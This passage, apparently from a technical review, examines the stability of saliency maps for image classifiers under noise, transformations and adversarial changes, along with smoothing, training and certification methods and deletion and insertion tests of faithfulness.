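Suppose the input moves from (0.501, 0.499) to (0.499, 0.501). The output, which is the maximum of the two values, is 0.501 at both points. Only the larger value affects the output, so the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The table also includes three other methods, with zero as the baseline or replacement value.

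| Method | Map at (0.501, 0.499) | Map at (0.499, 0.501) | Distance between maps | Distance divided by change in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 500 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.501, 0) | (0, 0.501) | 0.71 | about 250 |
| Occlusion | (0.002, 0) | (0, 0.002) | 0.003 | 1 |
| Shapley value | (0.2515, 0.2495) | (0.2495, 0.2515) | 0.003 | 1 |

If the two points were ten times closer together, the ratio for the gradient would be 5,000, but the distance between its maps would still be 1.41. The local Lipschitz constant can therefore grow without limit, while max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores are bounded. Rank correlation is −1 for all four methods because the order of the two inputs reverses in every row, even though the Shapley values moved by only 0.002.

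### Why the prediction has to stay the same

A saliency map explains the score of one class. If a small change to the image turns the prediction from "cat" into "dog", the map for the new prediction explains a different decision, so it need not look like the old one. Even if the tester computes the "cat" map for both images, the network now treats the picture differently, and a good map may need to show that. A tester who includes such pairs can therefore mistake instability in the network for instability in the maps.

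Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, compare two maps only if the classifier gives the same class the highest score for both images. They call the share of pairs that pass this check the retention rate. Neither the local Lipschitz estimate nor max-sensitivity includes such a check. The rule is still fairly loose, as the researchers acknowledge, because a network's confidence in the class could drop from 90% to 40% without changing the top class.

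### Noise, rotation and compression

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added random noise to MNIST digits. The network's confidence barely changed, but the maps varied considerably, and some of the LIME and occlusion maps changed dramatically. They then searched for the worst small change to each of 100 digits. These changes affected every method they tried, LIME most of all. They attribute LIME's sensitivity to its large segments, since a small change in the picture can alter the score of a whole segment.

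They ran the same search on a photograph of a bull mastiff. The altered photograph looked almost identical, and the network's confidence fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map was strikingly different. Because the search looked for the worst case, this example shows how much a map can change but doesn't tell us what is typical.

Random noise alone can greatly change which pixels score highest in a saliency map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in that group. This was true of the gradient, Integrated Gradients, and Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT, which divides the difference between the score and a reference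 score layer by layer. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, so this kind of noise is mainly a problem for people who interpret individual pixels.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested changes that are easy to see but common in practice: rotation by 15 degrees, a sideways shift of 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression. They used pictures from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and COCO (everyday scenes with several objects). They tested four networks and four attribution methods, including GradientSHAP, a method related to Integrated Gradients that estimates Shapley values by random sampling. The table gives the averages for ImageNet.

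| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap (Jaccard) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The paper rescales the rank correlation to run from 0 to 1, so that two unrelated maps get 0.5, and then averages it with the other two measures to get the combined score. It prints only the rescaled correlations, which the table above converts back. Integrated Gradients gets 0.60 on the rescaled measure, and the researchers conclude that it roughly preserves the order of the pixels, but the actual correlation is only about 0.21. Its Jaccard index of 0.06 means that the two maps share about 11 of their top 100 values.

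Saliency maps were less stable under rotation and translation than under changes of brightness and noise. Averaged over all methods except LIME, the combined score was 0.497 for rotation and translation, 0.557 for brightness and noise, and 0.576 for compression. But hardly any translated images kept their prediction, so the researchers describe the result as mainly a comparison of rotation with noise.

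How many pairs lie behind these scores is unclear, because the paper's retention rates contradict each other:

| Change | Retention | Dataset | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 30.9% | ImageNet | 63.3% |
| Translation | 0.1% | COCO | 28.9% |
| Brightness | 0.8% | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% |
| Noise | 34.5% | | |
| JPEG compression | 1.0% | | |
| Average | about 13% | Average | about 35% |

Both halves of the table should summarise the same tests, so their averages should be equal. Even the highest rates the paper lists for the five changes average only 40.8%, so no dataset could reach 63.3%. The paper also reports that the smallest group of retained pairs contains 553, but the highest retention rate for translation is 0.6%, or about 240 of the 40,000 ImageNet pictures.

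The exact figures deserve little weight for other reasons too. Grad-CAM's average combined score on ImageNet, 0.722, is below the lowest score that the text gives for any single network, 0.790. The networks also had no training on CIFAR-10 or COCO, and for COCO they apparently had a new, untrained final layer. The ranking may well hold, though, because Grad-CAM came first in every combination of dataset and network, and its lead is large.

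The comparison between rotation and noise is flawed because a correct map should turn with the image. The paper describes no step that turns the map back before comparing it with the original, so the measures count this movement as instability. A 15-degree rotation moves a point 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels, enough to put fine details of an Integrated Gradients map out of place. Grad-CAM's cells in these tests were typically 32 pixels wide, so the same movement shifts its map by less than one cell, and some of its stability therefore comes from its coarse resolution.

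### Changes that leave the picture alone

Maps can also change when the picture looks exactly the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed only the numbers that encode it. MNIST pictures usually run from 0 for black to 1 for white. The researchers subtracted 1 from every value, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and built a second network that cancels the shift. If m is the shift, a unit in its first layer computes

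w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

which is exactly what the same unit computes in the original network. The two networks therefore give the same output for every digit, and their gradients are identical too.

The gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave the same map for both networks. Gradient times input gave different maps, because pixels with a value of zero always score zero, and these were black in the original encoding but white in the shifted one. Layer-wise relevance propagation also gave different maps. Integrated Gradients gave different maps with a baseline of all zeros, but the same map with a black image as the baseline, since black shifts along with everything else. SmoothGrad gave the same map for both networks only when the method it averaged did.

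This test compares two networks, not two pictures. Their maps differ because the method compares the digit with a picture of all zeros, which is black in one encoding and white in the other. Both maps can be right, but a user who doesn't know about this comparison could draw opposite conclusions from them about which pixels matter.

Changing the method's settings has a similar effect. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) changed one setting at a time for 1,735 ImageNet photographs, keeping the picture, network and method the same. They used SSIM, which equals 1 for identical maps, to measure how similar each new map was to one from a reference setting.

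| What changed | SSIM, GoogLeNet | SSIM, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad: 100 to 800 noisy copies instead of 50 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion: patch one pixel wider or narrower | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Occlusion: patch between 5 and 53 pixels wide | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The random seed only determines which segments LIME hides, so running LIME twice on the same photograph can give noticeably different maps even though the network and the picture are the same. For SmoothGrad, the advice is that using more than 50 noisy copies of the image brings little visible change. Bansal and colleagues agree that the heatmaps can look stable, but the scores of individual pixels still shift.

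For occlusion, the right patch size depends on the size of the object. When a tennis ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map, because covering such a small part of the ball hardly affected the prediction. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger patches made the highlighted area extend well beyond it. A user who doesn't know the size of the relevant object in advance can't tell which of these maps to trust.

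### Changes chosen to move the map

A change chosen to alter the map has a much larger effect than random noise of the same size. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on their 512 photographs and found much larger drops in both rank correlation and top-1,000 overlap than with random noise. The predicted labels stayed the same, and the network's confidence did not change significantly. Integrated Gradients was the most robust of the three methods, but its maps could still be changed. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the highlighted region moved from the truck to a cloud above it for all three methods.

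Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made hardly visible changes to pictures so that the map of one closely resembled the map of another. For example, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. They did this for 100 photographs with each of six methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. No prediction changed, and the network's whole list of outputs typically moved by only about 0.001. The main experiments used VGG-16, and they report similar results for three other convolutional networks.

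Later experiments extend this to transformers. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, compared deliberate changes with plain random noise on ImageNet. They added up the absolute differences between the scores of two maps and divided by the total of the original map. By this measure, two maps of equal total that highlight entirely different pixels differ by 200%. These are the results for one of the milder settings:

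| Network and method | Deliberate change | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient | 56% | 46% |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 49% | 42% |
| ViT-B/16, gradient | 58% | 30% |
| ViT-B/16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 89% | 41% |

DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images. At this setting, the deliberate changes shifted the networks' confidence by less than two percentage points on average. On ResNet-18, noise altered the maps nearly as much as the deliberate change did, so most of the effect didn't depend on the change being deliberate. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the deliberate change had roughly twice the effect of noise.

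*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) studies CLIP, a vision-language model that matches pictures with text. The paper's maps show how similar each patch of a picture is to a phrase such as "bench". For three versions of CLIP, the paper compares the highest-scoring patches before and after a small deliberate change to the picture. The overlap between the two sets of patches, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. No probability changed by more than about 0.004.

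These figures show that CLIP's maps can shift while its predictions stay the same. They don't show how much of the shift came from deliberately trying to move the maps, because the results include no random-noise comparison like the one in *EXIAA*. In a separate test, a version of the procedure that only tried to preserve the prediction left an overlap of 0.72. The full procedure left a higher overlap, 0.79, even though the paper describes it as the one that moves the map.

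*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues mathematically that someone can also produce misleading maps by training the model to show them, rather than by altering the image.

### Why a small change can have a large effect

A prediction can hold steady while the map moves because the map often depends on the slope of the class score, and a function can change its slope without changing its value. For a small change δ to the picture,

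gradient at (x + δ) − gradient at x ≈ H × δ

where H, the Hessian, is the table of all second derivatives of the score. The second derivatives measure how quickly the slope itself changes, or how curved the function is. A linear classifier has no curvature, so its gradient is the same for every picture. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola saw this in a small example with two inputs. LIME and SHAP gave steady results for a linear classifier, but for a neural network their results varied considerably between neighbouring points.

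The number of pixels matters as well. Ghorbani and colleagues consider the simple model f(x) = g(w·x), in which g is some curved function. If every input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each derivative changes by the fraction

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If the weights are all the same size and the vector w has length 1, the sum in brackets is the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Tiny changes to every pixel can therefore add up to a large effect on the slope. In line with this, the researchers found the maps of CIFAR-10 pictures harder to disturb than those of ImageNet photographs, although they also used a different network for each.

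In this simple model, every derivative changes by the same fraction, so the map gets stronger or weaker but the order of the pixels stays the same. The image change that alters the map most also alters the prediction most. But Ghorbani and colleagues found that in networks with more layers, the direction that most affects the map can be at right angles to the one that most affects the prediction, so the map can change without the prediction changing.

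Dombrowski and colleagues explain geometrically how the gradient can change a lot while the class score stays constant. The pictures to which the network gives exactly the same class score form a surface in the space of possible pictures, and the gradient is always perpendicular to that surface. The more sharply the surface bends, the more a short step along it turns the gradient.

For max(x₁, x₂) = 0.501, the "surface" is a line with a right-angled corner at (0.501, 0.501). The two points in the earlier example lie on either side of this corner. They are only 0.004 apart along the line, but the gradient turns by 90 degrees between them.

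ReLU networks are full of such corners. The function max(x₁, x₂) is itself a small ReLU network, since it equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Between corners the gradient of a ReLU network doesn't change at all, and at a corner it jumps. To measure the curvature, Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLU with a smooth approximation,

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βz))

which gets closer to the ReLU as β increases. They then prove a limit on how much the gradient, scaled to length 1, can differ between two nearby pictures p and q with the same score:

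‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q) ≤ β × C × d(p, q)

Here n is the scaled gradient, λ is the sharpest curvature nearby, d is the distance along the surface and C depends on the network's weights. As β grows and the softplus approaches a ReLU, the bound on the right also grows, eventually becoming too large to guarantee anything. Reducing β tightens the bound, and one method for making maps more stable is based on this. The distance along a curved surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two pictures, so nearly identical pictures may be far apart along the surface.

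The theorem gives an upper limit and covers only the gradient. It explains why large changes are possible but doesn't show that they must occur. For the other methods, the evidence is experimental.

### Is a changed map wrong?

A gradient map can change completely and still be correct, as the example with the two patches of snow showed. For the maximum function, a gradient map that stayed the same would be wrong at one of the two points. Ghorbani and colleagues also say that their maps can change and still be correct, and they attribute the fragility to the network. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* warns that forcing maps to be less sensitive could push them towards a constant map that explains nothing.

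The defence is sound for the plain gradient because its map is, by definition, the network's local sensitivity. It doesn't automatically extend to other methods. Guided Backpropagation modifies the backward pass, so its map can change because of that modification as well as because of the network. When LIME gives a new map after a change of seed, the difference can only come from LIME, because the network's computation hasn't changed. CLIP's patch maps compare individual patches with a phrase, while the prediction comes from a separate summary of the whole picture, so the maps don't directly measure the decision they are supposed to explain.

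A saliency map can show the network's gradient correctly and still be unhelpful. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If an invisible change to the scan moves the highlighted area, the maps hardly help the doctor, even if both show the gradient correctly. The doctor wants to know which tissue supports the diagnosis, and needs an answer that holds for practically identical scans.

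For the maximum function, the Shapley value is steadier while still depending on the function. It credits the two inputs almost equally at both points, because either one alone would produce an output of about 0.5. This suggests that a method can be both stable and faithful if it measures something that varies little between neighbouring inputs. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that stability isn't strictly opposed to faithfulness, but that a map that is faithful at a single point may differ from one that is faithful on average over its neighbourhood. The gradient of the maximum function, for example, would be close to (½, ½) at both points if it were averaged over a neighbourhood much wider than 0.002.

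Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right amount of stability depends on what the map is for. An engineer tracing one output back to its causes should see everything that influenced it, including background noise that mattered only in that picture. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the pictures, such as a disease, needs the features the network uses consistently. They argue that a map for this second purpose may have to be more stable than the network.

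## Can maps be made more stable?

Some researchers keep the trained network and change how they calculate the map, but the new calculation can describe the network less exactly. Others train the network so that its class score has less curvature, which makes even the plain gradient more stable but often makes the classifier less accurate.

### Smoothing the class score

The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501). To round off the corner that causes the jump, we can replace the maximum with a log-sum-exp function:

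f(x₁, x₂) = T × log(exp(x₁/T) + exp(x₂/T))

The temperature T sets how rounded the corner is. With T = 0.1, the gradient changes only from about (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505). The distance between the two maps, divided by the change in the input, falls from 500 to 5. This ratio is at most 1/(2T) for any pair of inputs, which is 5 when T = 0.1.

But the new map describes a different function. At (0.501, 0.499), the smoothed function outputs 0.569, while the true maximum is 0.501. Its map gives x₂ almost half the credit, although a tiny change to x₂ has no effect on the true maximum. Far from the corner, the two functions nearly agree, and at (0.9, 0.1) the smoothed map is (0.9997, 0.0003).

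The same replacement works in a full network. The maximum can be written as a small ReLU network, and replacing its ReLU with a softplus with β = 1/T gives exactly the log-sum-exp. Dombrowski and colleagues make this replacement in every layer, but only when computing the map, so the original network still makes the predictions. A β of about 1 worked well. For pictures they had altered to produce a false map, lowering β restored the original map with every saliency method they tried. An attacker who knows about the replacement can target the smoothed map directly, but that map proved much harder to change.

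Averaging over noise has a similar effect. For the maximum function, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives (0.506, 0.494) at the first point, almost the same as the log-sum-exp. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, proved that the SmoothGrad map of any network is the exact gradient of another function, namely the class score averaged over noisy copies of the picture. If the score always lies between −F and F, the Lipschitz constant of this map is at most

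2F / σ²

so doubling the noise cuts the limit to a quarter. The softplus swap is cheaper, since it needs one pass through the network where SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, try to measure how much less faithful a map becomes when it is smoothed. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradient of the real network and the gradient of the smoothed function that the map describes. Many methods leave that function implicit, so the researchers estimate the gap indirectly by comparing the map's average spatial frequency, a measure of its fine detail, with that of the plain gradient. The table gives their results for two versions of a small convolutional network, one trained with ReLUs and the other with softplus units (β = 0.9), on images from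 Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes.

| Method | ReLU network: detail | ReLU network: gap | Softplus network: detail | Softplus network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

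The plain gradient of the softplus network is smoother than the SmoothGrad map of the ReLU network, and it needs no substitute function. This is a good reason to smooth the network before training instead of afterwards, although ReLU networks usually learn faster.

The gap is a weak measure of faithfulness. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, and the estimate does not depend on where the detail is, so a map with the right texture in the wrong corner of the picture would also have no gap. Integrated Gradients has a gap of only 0.007 even though it measures something quite different from the gradient.

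*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) uses another measure, infidelity, which is low when a map correctly predicts how the output responds to changes in the input. Replacing ReLUs with softplus units, and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small window) with log-sum-exp, made the maps more robust and lowered their infidelity.

### Penalising unstable maps in training

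Training normally minimises a loss, a number that is high when the network's predictions are wrong. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, added a penalty for unstable maps:

loss(x) + λ × max over x′ near x of Σᵢ |IGᵢ(x, x′)|

Here Integrated Gradients runs from the training picture x to a slightly altered copy x′ and divides the change in the loss among the pixels. Some pixels may raise the loss while others lower it, so without the absolute values their contributions could cancel out, and the penalty could be small even though the map had changed a great deal. With λ = 1 and no absolute values, the whole expression becomes the highest loss of any picture near x. Minimising that is adversarial training, an existing method for protecting predictions against deliberate changes.

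Chen and colleagues tested the maps with Ghorbani and colleagues' procedure for moving a map without changing the prediction. They used MNIST, Fashion MNIST, and photographs of traffic signs (GTSRB) and flowers. The table shows how many of the 100 highest-scoring pixels (1,000 for flowers) stayed in place, with the accuracy on unaltered pictures in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Map penalty | Both |
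|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 47% (99.2%) | 63% (98.4%) | 71% (98.7%) | 72% (98.3%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 39% (90.9%) | 46% (85.7%) | 59% (85.1%) | 72% (85.4%) |
| Traffic signs | 54% (98.6%) | 69% (97.6%) | 75% (97.0%) | 74% (95.7%) |
| Flowers | 8% (86.8%) | 56% (83.8%) | 65% (85.3%) | 66% (82.4%) |

The gains are large, but for the flowers adversarial training alone achieved most of the improvement. The paper's claim that its method is consistently better than adversarial training at stabilising maps holds by rank correlation only for the combined version. The map penalty alone did slightly worse than adversarial training on Fashion MNIST and on the flowers.

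The penalty is also hard to minimise. When training on MNIST stopped, the ordinary loss was about 1, while the penalty term was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives the penalty requires are the cause. They also found that training became very unstable in deeper networks.

Wang and colleagues looked for something cheaper. They penalise the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss, which limits how far the gradient can turn over a short step. The second derivatives of a ReLU network's class scores are zero between its corners, so they use a formula in which all the curvature comes from the final conversion of class scores into probabilities:

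H ≈ W × (diag(p) − p pᵀ) × Wᵀ

where p is the list of class probabilities and W contains the gradients of the class scores. The corners themselves don't appear in this formula, so the penalty can only affect them indirectly. On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures it still made maps about as stable as adversarial training did, and sometimes more so. Chen and colleagues' penalty gave the most stable maps in the same comparison, but it took much longer to train, cost accuracy and depended heavily on the random starting weights.

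Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, trained with three measures at once. They used softplus units, whose second derivative never exceeds β/4. They applied weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, because they had proved that the weights also limit the Hessian. And they penalised the sum of the squares of all its entries. Computing these entries one row at a time would take a backward pass for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. But if v is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, then

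average of ‖H × v‖² = sum of the squares of all entries of H

and each random draw costs only two backward passes. Each measure made maps steadier under random noise, and the combination worked best. Their networks reached up to 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the small change to each training picture that raises the loss most, and then trains the network on the altered picture. In the usual version, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The worst change therefore moves each value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and for small ε

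worst loss ≈ loss(x) + ε × Σᵢ |∂loss/∂xᵢ|

Minimising the worst loss thus also keeps the sum of the absolute derivatives small. A penalty on this sum is called an L1 penalty, and it favours sparse gradients, in which most values are close to zero. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.42.

This short calculation only describes what happens near one picture with a fixed set of weights. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a result about the trained network as a whole. They consider ReLU networks with a single hidden layer and two classes, and let the number of pictures and units grow while ε and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. In the limit, training selects a classifier that minimises the ordinary loss and, among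 all such classifiers, has the lowest value of

average of Σᵢ |∂f/∂xᵢ| over the data + α × (complexity of f)

The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain losses, and it doesn't extend to deep networks. In experiments with two deep networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, even a small ε made the gradients much sparser while accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. Sparsity did not increase when the researchers limited the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel value. This fits the explanation, because the corresponding penalty is the length of the gradient, which is the same for (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71).

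Sparse maps aren't necessarily stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measured stability in two ways. When added noise changed the pictures but not the prediction, the maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of ordinary networks, as measured by SSIM. But adversarially trained networks did worse on relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores.

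One attempt to correct this smooths the network's feature maps. After the first block of layers, it blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals. The table shows the relative output stability of the plain gradient with three kinds of blur; lower values are better.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, Gaussian blur | Adversarial, mean filter | Adversarial, median filter |
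|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 | 12.16 | 10.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.59 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 2.52 | 2.55 |

The Gaussian blur, which the researchers chose for their main experiments, undid about two thirds of the damage on Fashion MNIST, most of it on Imagenette and almost none on CIFAR-10. The other filters sometimes did better than ordinary training, but not reliably. For Integrated Gradients on Fashion MNIST, for example, the median filter raised the figure from 9.19 to 11.94.

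The damage may also be smaller than these figures suggest. The measure divides the change in the maps by the change in the class scores, and adversarial training is meant to keep the network's output from changing. If the scores change less, the ratio rises even when the maps change no more than before.

The loss of accuracy is a more serious cost:

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, Gaussian blur |
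|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated their trust in the classification at 2.02 for the ordinary networks, 3.08 for the adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for those with the blur. The maps of the last two groups were easier to read, but they led the students to put more trust in networks that are wrong about twice as often as the ordinary ones.

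### Certified maps

The experiments so far show how much maps moved under the changes that the researchers tried. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee for every change up to a certain size, including ones that nobody has tried. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give such guarantees for individual pixels. They treat the map as a segmentation, a division of the picture into labelled regions, because a method for certifying segmentations already existed. The procedure has four steps:

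1. Choose a percentage K, label the top K% of the map's pixels 1 ("important") and label the rest 0.
2. Repeat this for 100 copies of the picture with random noise of standard deviation σ = 0.15.
3. Keep a pixel's label if the copies show, with 99.9% confidence, that noise produces this label more than a fraction τ = 0.75 of the time.
4. Leave all other pixels unlabelled.

The labels that remain can't change as long as the total change to the picture, ‖δ‖, is smaller than

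R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The procedure only needs to run the attribution method, so it works with any method and any network.

The guarantee applies to the new map of labels, not to the original heatmap. It also covers only very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by about 0.07 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The random noise in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment altered every value by 8, about 120 times as much. Raising σ increases the radius, but fewer pixels then keep a label. With 100 copies, raising τ to 0.95 left almost every method with no certified pixels.

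Anani and colleagues certified 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs. They measured the share of pixels that received a label. They also arranged photographs of four different classes in a two-by-two grid and checked how many of the pixels labelled "important" fell in the photograph of the class being explained.

For maps computed at the input, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. The gradient, Guided Backpropagation, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had almost none. Maps computed at the last layer that keeps track of position were generally more stable, as expected from their coarseness. Overall, RISE and relevance propagation best balanced stability, localisation and faithfulness. The researchers measured faithfulness by deleting the certified pixels. They didn't test relevance propagation on the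 one transformer, ViT-B/16, where RISE was clearly the best choice.

The guarantee requires a lot of computation. Each RISE map in these experiments used 6,000 masks, so mapping 100 noisy copies of one photograph takes 600,000 runs of the network.

### Stable maps that explain nothing

At the last layer of the convolutional networks, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the highest share of certified pixels. Their maps were an almost constant grid pattern, which Anani and colleagues attribute to max-pooling. A completely constant map would pass certification at any radius. In the test with four photographs, the maps from these two methods did no better than chance at locating the right one.

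Stronger smoothing also pushes maps towards a constant. Raising the temperature of the log-sum-exp from 0.1 to 10 lowers the limit on the map's rate of change from 5 to 0.05. The map at (0.9, 0.1) is then about (0.52, 0.48), even though the true maximum there depends only on x₁. As the temperature rises further, the map approaches (½, ½) everywhere.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) describes a form of smoothing that averages the classifier's output over copies of the picture in which each feature is kept with probability λ. At λ = 1 this is the original classifier, and smoothing increases as λ falls. Mild smoothing improves stability but slightly reduces accuracy. At λ = 0 every feature is removed, so the classifier gives the same answer for every picture.

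The ordinary loss prevents this outcome in the training methods, because a network that ignores its input can't classify pictures, but it doesn't ensure that the maps are faithful. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with one trained on noisy pictures and with a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions. They tested each map by adding a faint copy of it to the picture and measuring how far the network's accuracy fell. The Bayesian network did consistently well with the plain gradient, but robust networks in general didn't have more faithful maps, even though their maps looked more plausible. Nielsen and colleagues note that low sensitivity to noise doesn't show how important the highlighted pixels are to the model. A stability score is therefore useful only together with a test of whether the network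 relies on those pixels.

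## How can faithfulness be measured by removing parts of the image?

The most direct way to test whether a network relies on the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest is to remove those pixels and see whether the class score falls. This test doesn't use region annotations, so it doesn't penalize a map for highlighting background that the network uses.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, popularised two such tests. The deletion test has four steps:

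1. Record the network's probability for the class in question.
2. Set the N pixels with the highest scores to zero and record the probability again.
3. Continue with the next N pixels until the whole picture is blank.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

If the recorded probabilities are h₀, h₁, …, hₙ, the area is approximately

area = (1/n) × Σ (hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ) / 2, with i from 1 to n

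An early fall gives a small area, so a lower deletion score is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels, beginning with those that have the highest saliency scores. An early rise gives a large area, so a higher insertion score is better.

The two tests can disagree. Take the earlier function in which either of two inputs is enough, let the inputs be a car's two headlights, and add a patch of sky, x₃, that has no effect:

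f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

All three inputs are 1 in the picture and 0 when removed, and for simplicity insertion also starts from zeros.

| Order of the parts in the map | Deletion curve | Deletion score | Insertion curve | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| headlight, headlight, sky | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| headlight, sky, headlight | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
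| sky, headlight, headlight | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

The middle map gets the best possible insertion score and the worst possible deletion score, because a good deletion score depends on ranking all the evidence early, while a good insertion score only requires ranking enough of it early.

Petsiuk and colleagues also had reasons for using a different fill in each test. When they inserted pixels into an evenly coloured canvas, the sharp edges of an oval region could lead the network to classify it as a balloon. A blurred canvas avoids such edges, but blurring does not work for deletion because a good classifier can infer the missing details of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

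*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real picture, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary one. But deletion still ends at a blank picture, so this advantage applies mainly to the first steps. The paper also reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion.

In the original experiments on ResNet-50, RISE scored better than Grad-CAM on both tests, with 0.108 against 0.123 for deletion and 0.727 against 0.677 for insertion. RISE works by blacking out parts of the image, much as the deletion test does, which may partly explain its lead.

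### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. Two other measures use the scores themselves. For a map φ and a random change I to the picture, infidelity is the average squared error of the map's prediction:

infidelity(φ) = average over I of (Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The sum is the drop in the class score that the map predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Lower is better.

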